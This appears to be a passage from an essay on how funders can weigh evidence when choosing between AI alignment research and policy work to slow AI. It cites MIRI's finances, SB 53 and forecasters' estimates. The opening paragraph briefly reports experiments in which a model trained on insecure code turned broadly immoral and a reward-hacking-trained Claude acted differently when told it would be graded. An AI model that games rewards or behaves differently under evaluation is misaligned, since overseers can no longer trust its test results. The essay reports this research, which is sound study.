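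People may disagree about which direction the evidence points. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. This looked like bad news, but some people in AI safety, including MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, speculated that it was very good news, because the effects of training on a few good examples might spread just as widely. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers complicated both readings by training a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. It was no worse than the ordinary version at tasks unrelated to grading or hacking, unless they told it that it would be graded.

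### Why strong evidence is scarce

The first cause is that the final outcome has not happened yet. Until smarter systems exist, audit scores may be the same whether today's methods will keep working on those systems or fail.

There are also few cases to learn from. Nobody has tried an international halt on AI, and only a handful of laws cover frontier models. One surprising success or failure could change how effective either field appears.

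Funders often see results only after the money has been spent. MIRI took about three years to conclude that its 2017 research push had largely failed. In December 2025, at most about three years after it began turning towards policy, MIRI thought it was too early to assess confidently what its bestselling book had achieved. It reported that members of Congress had called the book valuable to their thinking, but it did not know whether they would act.

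Finally, each side defines success differently. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, so a transparency law like SB 53 falls far short of its goal. Leike wants an AI that can be trusted to do research, and Lifland looks at how many months a rule delays dangerous AI. He estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Someone who saw the same delay as a sign that a developer was willing to slow down might call it a success.

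### Where evidence does constrain the answer

Evidence still limits what a funder can reasonably believe. A funder who assumed that the EU would leave its new powers unused had to reconsider when the AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026. The Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which contradicted the assumption that the law would catch any serious incident. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment tests never influence a release.

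Evidence can also show what an organisation would do with more money. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve, $6 million short of its target of two years' spending. The first few million dollars from new donors would therefore have gone mostly to its reserves, although MIRI says that more financial security helps it hire. In the end it raised just over $1.8 million and secured all of a $1.6 million matching grant. Donors can learn this from MIRI's accounts whatever they believe about superintelligence.

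The invented grants in the last calculation offer a test of the claim that priors dominate. Good evidence that the law worked would put the campaign ahead under either view of how hard alignment is. The ranking would depend on that view only if the law changed little. On these numbers, priors decide the answer today partly because evidence on whether the law changed conduct is missing. The example leaves out harm and different kinds of governance work, on which evidence is harder to get.

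People sometimes change their minds by a lot. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Taking the middle of each range, his odds fell by a factor of about 12. One reason was that current models were more aligned than he had expected. Transformer does not report whether he also changed what he funds.

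Others did change where they put money or effort. Garriga-Alonso left his job after observing the behavior of language models, which he calls "really nice and somewhat naive" in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* MIRI rebuilt its budget around communications and policy. Amodei, who had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators after the acceleration and the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient Giving increased its total AI spending partly because AI abilities were progressing rapidly, though that evidence did not show how to divide the money.

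Most of these changes followed observations of AI systems. Only MIRI also relied on the results of its own programmes, because its research had disappointed and its public communication had done better than expected. Arguments can also change people's views. Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged private statements on almost exactly this choice and revised them in response to each other. They convinced each other on many points, and their positions had "converged a lot" by the time they published *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* in November 2026.
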